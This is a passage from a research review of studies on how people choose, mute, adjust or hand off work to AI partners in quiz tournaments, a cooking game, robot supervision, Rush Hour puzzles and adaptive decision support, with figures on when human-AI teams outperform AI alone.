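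No human took part, so these results show that choosing well between two partners can help, but not that people can do it. Human players may have chosen well in eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Teams of people and chess programs consistently took first place, even though programs were already stronger than people. The players said it helped to know their program's strengths and weaknesses, but they could also use it to analyze positions rather than just pick one of two moves. The trained manager's knowledge would be hard to teach. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested 15 features that a player might look for, such as the number of attacking moves available. No single feature explained the manager's choices well, and a simple weighted sum of the features ended up always choosing the same program.

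### Drafting and muting quiz partners

People chose well among AI partners in a recent quiz competition. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams. Before each round, every team drafted two AI partners from a pool. The players knew the AIs only by nickname and had to work out from earlier rounds which ones were good. The 16 AIs ranged from about 30% to 80% accuracy on the questions.

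Teams tended to draft the better AIs earlier. The correlation (1 would be a perfect match) between an AI's place in the draft and the points it earned was 0.76 at the in-person tournament and 0.57 online. With only eight AIs in each tournament, the online figure could be due to chance. No team had its partners assigned at random, so the tournaments don't show how many points teams gained by choosing their partners.

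Teams also controlled when their AIs could act. In one part of the game, a moderator read clues that became steadily easier, and any human or AI player could buzz in. If a player answered wrong before the moderator finished reading, the team lost 5 points and none of its members could answer that question again. AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes, compared with 20.0% for people. After any question, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game.

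Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened without muting. Eight of the nine teams did better than they would have if they had left their AIs on throughout, and these eight achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how the AIs would perform. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and missed points its AIs would have won. Only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost the team points. These are estimates, because nobody knows whether a person would have answered correctly if an AI had not buzzed first.

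Deciding whether to mute the AI is easier than deciding whether to delegate each photograph. Players could watch the AI's record over many questions, and a single decision covered the rest of the game. They had to judge how reliable the AI was, rather than whether their own answer to a difficult question was right.

In the other part of the game, teams answered, saw their two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored 77.6%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, 1.05 times that score. In some cases, the discussion produced a right answer that neither the people nor the AIs had given at first.

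This is strong evidence of complementarity with the AIs the teams had drafted, but the best AI in the pool, at about 80%, may have come close to the teams' score. The question writers targeted known weaknesses of both people and AIs, which left more room for each to help the other. People also had a second chance to think about each question before the final answer.

The players seem to have improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Each round had its own theme, so differences in the questions may explain some of the rise. The AIs' confidence scores helped little with these choices, and players who relied on them were right only 52.3% of the time.

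Ordinary users may choose their AIs less well than quiz players who see the results. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that averaging several opinions or taking a majority vote usually works better than letting people select which advice to follow. People may also choose an AI for reasons other than accuracy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants first compared advisers' answers and then selected advisers for new tasks. Between the two stages, their choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points toward the adviser most aligned with their values. This preference is reasonable when a decision depends on values, but on a factual question, an AI that thinks like its user may make the same mistakes.

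### Setting a partner's behavior

Users may also value the choice itself. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let players adjust an AI partner in the cooperative cooking game. During training, the researchers randomly varied the AI's rewards for putting onions in the pot, plating soup and delivering it, so that one policy learned many ways of playing. Players could then encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of two kinds of behavior, adding onions and delivering soup (which included plating it).

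In the main experiment, 116 people each played in two of five kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with a partner they could adjust, three with a partner whose fixed settings they could see, and three with a partner whose settings they couldn't see. They then picked a partner for a final round. After statistical adjustment for scores, people were most likely to pick the adjustable partner in every kitchen.

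Seeing the settings made the partner seem more predictable, but being able to change them did not make it seem any more so. People did rate the adjustable partner as more effective and more enjoyable than one with fixed, visible settings, by a little under one point on a 21-point scale. These comparisons also held the score constant, so they measure people's preferences, not whether control improved their play.

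People don't seem to have picked their settings for the final round simply to maximize their scores. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings had scored as well or better. In a fourth, they were split between two settings, neither of which was the best. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, the AI had to do all the jobs covered by the settings, and most people made the obvious choice to encourage everything.

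McDonald and Gonzalez think people may have accepted lower scores in exchange for a more predictable partner, since an AI that concentrates on one job is easier to plan around. People may also not have known which of the nine possible combinations of settings scored best, as they had only three practice rounds with the adjustable partner in each kitchen. Either way, letting people choose the AI's behavior did not reliably lead them to the highest-scoring settings.

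The varied training improved performance even when nobody used the controls. In a separate experiment with 59 people, the researchers hid the settings and left them all neutral. Teams with this AI delivered more dishes than teams with an ordinary self-play AI in four of the five kitchens. They did not improve in the fifth, Forced Coordination, probably because the settings affected only one of the two cooks' jobs.

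### Choosing while the clock runs

In a real-time task, someone supervising several robots may spend so long working out which one needs help that another gets into trouble.

Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) tried to automate that choice in *Scaled Autonomy*. Twelve people supervised simulated robots that drove themselves imperfectly toward a goal, and each person could take over one robot at a time. Each person first managed four robots, few enough to monitor, and the researchers trained a model on which robot the person chose to control. Each person then managed 12 robots, either choosing which one to control or having the software switch them at regular intervals to the one the model predicted they would choose.

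When someone took over a robot, the model treated that robot as needing help more than the others. In simulations with a virtual operator, it identified the operator's preferred robot 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a model that treated every unchosen robot as not needing help.

The human-robot teams did significantly better with automatic switching. A pilot version of the software only highlighted a robot and let people decide, but they tended to find this confusing and preferred the automatic version. The software relied on each person's judgment, which it had learned when the task was easy enough for them to choose well, so they didn't have to apply that judgment to 12 robots at once. The study did not compare these teams with the same 12 robots running unaided, so it can't establish complementarity.

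In another experiment, sharing the choice with software made no detectable difference. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), 20 people guided a robot through a simulated disaster site to a victim and back. They could steer it with a joystick or click on a destination and let it drive itself. Ten people decided on their own when to switch between the two, and for the other ten the software could switch too. Both groups got faster with practice, and by the fifth run they averaged 280 and 282 seconds.

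With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The two conditions also barely differed, because the software made an average of only 1.3 switches in the first run and 0.6 in the fifth. There was little to gain from better timing either, because each run had only one 30-second period of sensor noise, which made automatic driving less reliable, and one 30-second mental task, which distracted the person. Nobody had to stay at one level of autonomy throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether switching was better than leaving the robot to drive itself.

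*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of choosing in money, which makes it easiest to see. Sixty-six people played Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free a red one. The cars move only when somebody moves them, but each puzzle started with a budget of $3 that fell by 1 cent every second. Each move by the AI, which always followed a shortest solution, took another 5 cents from the budget. People kept part of what was left as a bonus.

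A third of the participants had no AI. Another third could press a button for help and choose how many moves they wanted. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, and the AI would help if they did nothing for that long, such as ten seconds. A request for five moves cost 25 cents plus up to 5 cents for the time the AI took to make them, so it paid off only if the person would have needed more than about half a minute to make the same progress.

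People with AI help wasted fewer moves but got no further through the puzzles overall than people without it. They also had less money left, but the difference was statistically significant only for the timer group (p = 0.049, versus 0.08 for the button group). People using the button paused for an average of 4.7 seconds before asking for help, longer than most of their other pauses. With the timer, the decision to get help was already made, much as continuous support let pilots plan before an emergency, but people then waited an average of 7.3 seconds for help to arrive.

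Help was more useful when people were likely to be stuck. On the two hardest puzzles, the button group was ahead of the group without AI for part of the time. At a full second per move, an AI working alone could not have finished the hardest puzzle within the budget, because the shortest solution had 55 moves and would have cost $3.30. People may therefore gain from buying a few moves at the right time, but it was hard for them to judge when help was worth the price because they didn't know how many moves a puzzle needed.

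The timer group nevertheless viewed the AI more positively than the button group did, even when they had little money left. As in the cooking game, people did not reliably prefer what improved the result.

### Letting a machine choose the help

If people are bad at choosing what help to get and choosing takes time, a machine could choose for them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this approach in two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In each question, people read about a fictional person's health and goals and chose the better of two sets of exercises. The system could give no help, show only an explanation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or offer a button that revealed both.

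The researchers first collected data from 142 people who received these kinds of help in varied combinations. An algorithm then estimated which kind worked best in each of 64 situations. The situations differed in the topic of the question, how well the person had done at the start and so far, whether they enjoyed thinking hard, and whether the AI's recommendation was right. The researchers trained one version of the system to maximize accuracy on the current question and another to help people learn.

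In both experiments, people did better with the accuracy version than when they were given a recommendation and explanation every time. In the second, they also did better with it than with explanations alone or a random mix of help. The table shows where Buçinca and colleagues found complementarity.

| Experiment | Group | AI alone | People with chosen help | Ratio to AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
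| First | People who enjoy thinking hard more | 71.4% | 75% | 1.05 |
| Second | People who enjoy thinking hard less | 73.3% | 77% | 1.05 |

Complementarity appeared in a different group each time, so it is not clear who benefits most. The gain over fixed help is more consistent, but it depends on information a real system would not normally have, namely whether the AI's recommendation was right. The system used this information to mostly show good recommendations and withhold bad ones. Each question had only two options, so a program with the same information could have scored 100% without a person by choosing the other option whenever the recommendation was wrong.

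An article from Harvard's engineering school says the system takes the AI's confidence into account, but in the experiments that measure was simply whether the AI was correct. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the experiment simple. A real system would have to estimate whether the AI was correct, and AI confidence was a weak guide in the quiz.

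The selection model shows how accurate that estimate would have to be. In an invented example, the AI is right 70% of the time, and people are right 60% of the time without advice, 90% with good advice and 40% with bad advice. Always showing the advice gives 75% accuracy. A system that perfectly separated good advice from bad would raise this to 81%, but one that judged only 70% of cases correctly would lower it to about 73%. To beat always showing the advice, the system would have to judge more than about 78% of cases correctly. A machine that chooses the help therefore has to judge it accurately, just as a person would, although it may take less time and effort.

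One result supports choosing the AI strategy for people instead of leaving the choice to them. When people had to press a button to see the help, those who enjoyed thinking hard opened it 52% of the time, and the others 21%. People who rarely pressed the button would have missed most of the good advice as well as the bad.

Learning was harder to improve than accuracy. The version designed for learning produced more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who enjoyed thinking less than others did. In the second experiment, explanations without recommendations helped this group learn more than full advice did, but also led them to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. Even when a machine chooses the type of help, someone still has to decide whether a correct answer now matters more than the person's later skill.

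Another system switches between two AIs instead of between forms of help. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) starts from the observation that people trust an AI more if it agrees with them where they feel confident. One of the system's AIs tends to agree with the person, and the other makes up for their weaknesses. Team accuracy was up to 9% higher than with a standard AI, even though each of the two was less accurate alone than the standard AI. The risk is that an AI that agrees with a confident person can't correct them when they are wrong. In the quiz tournaments, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.
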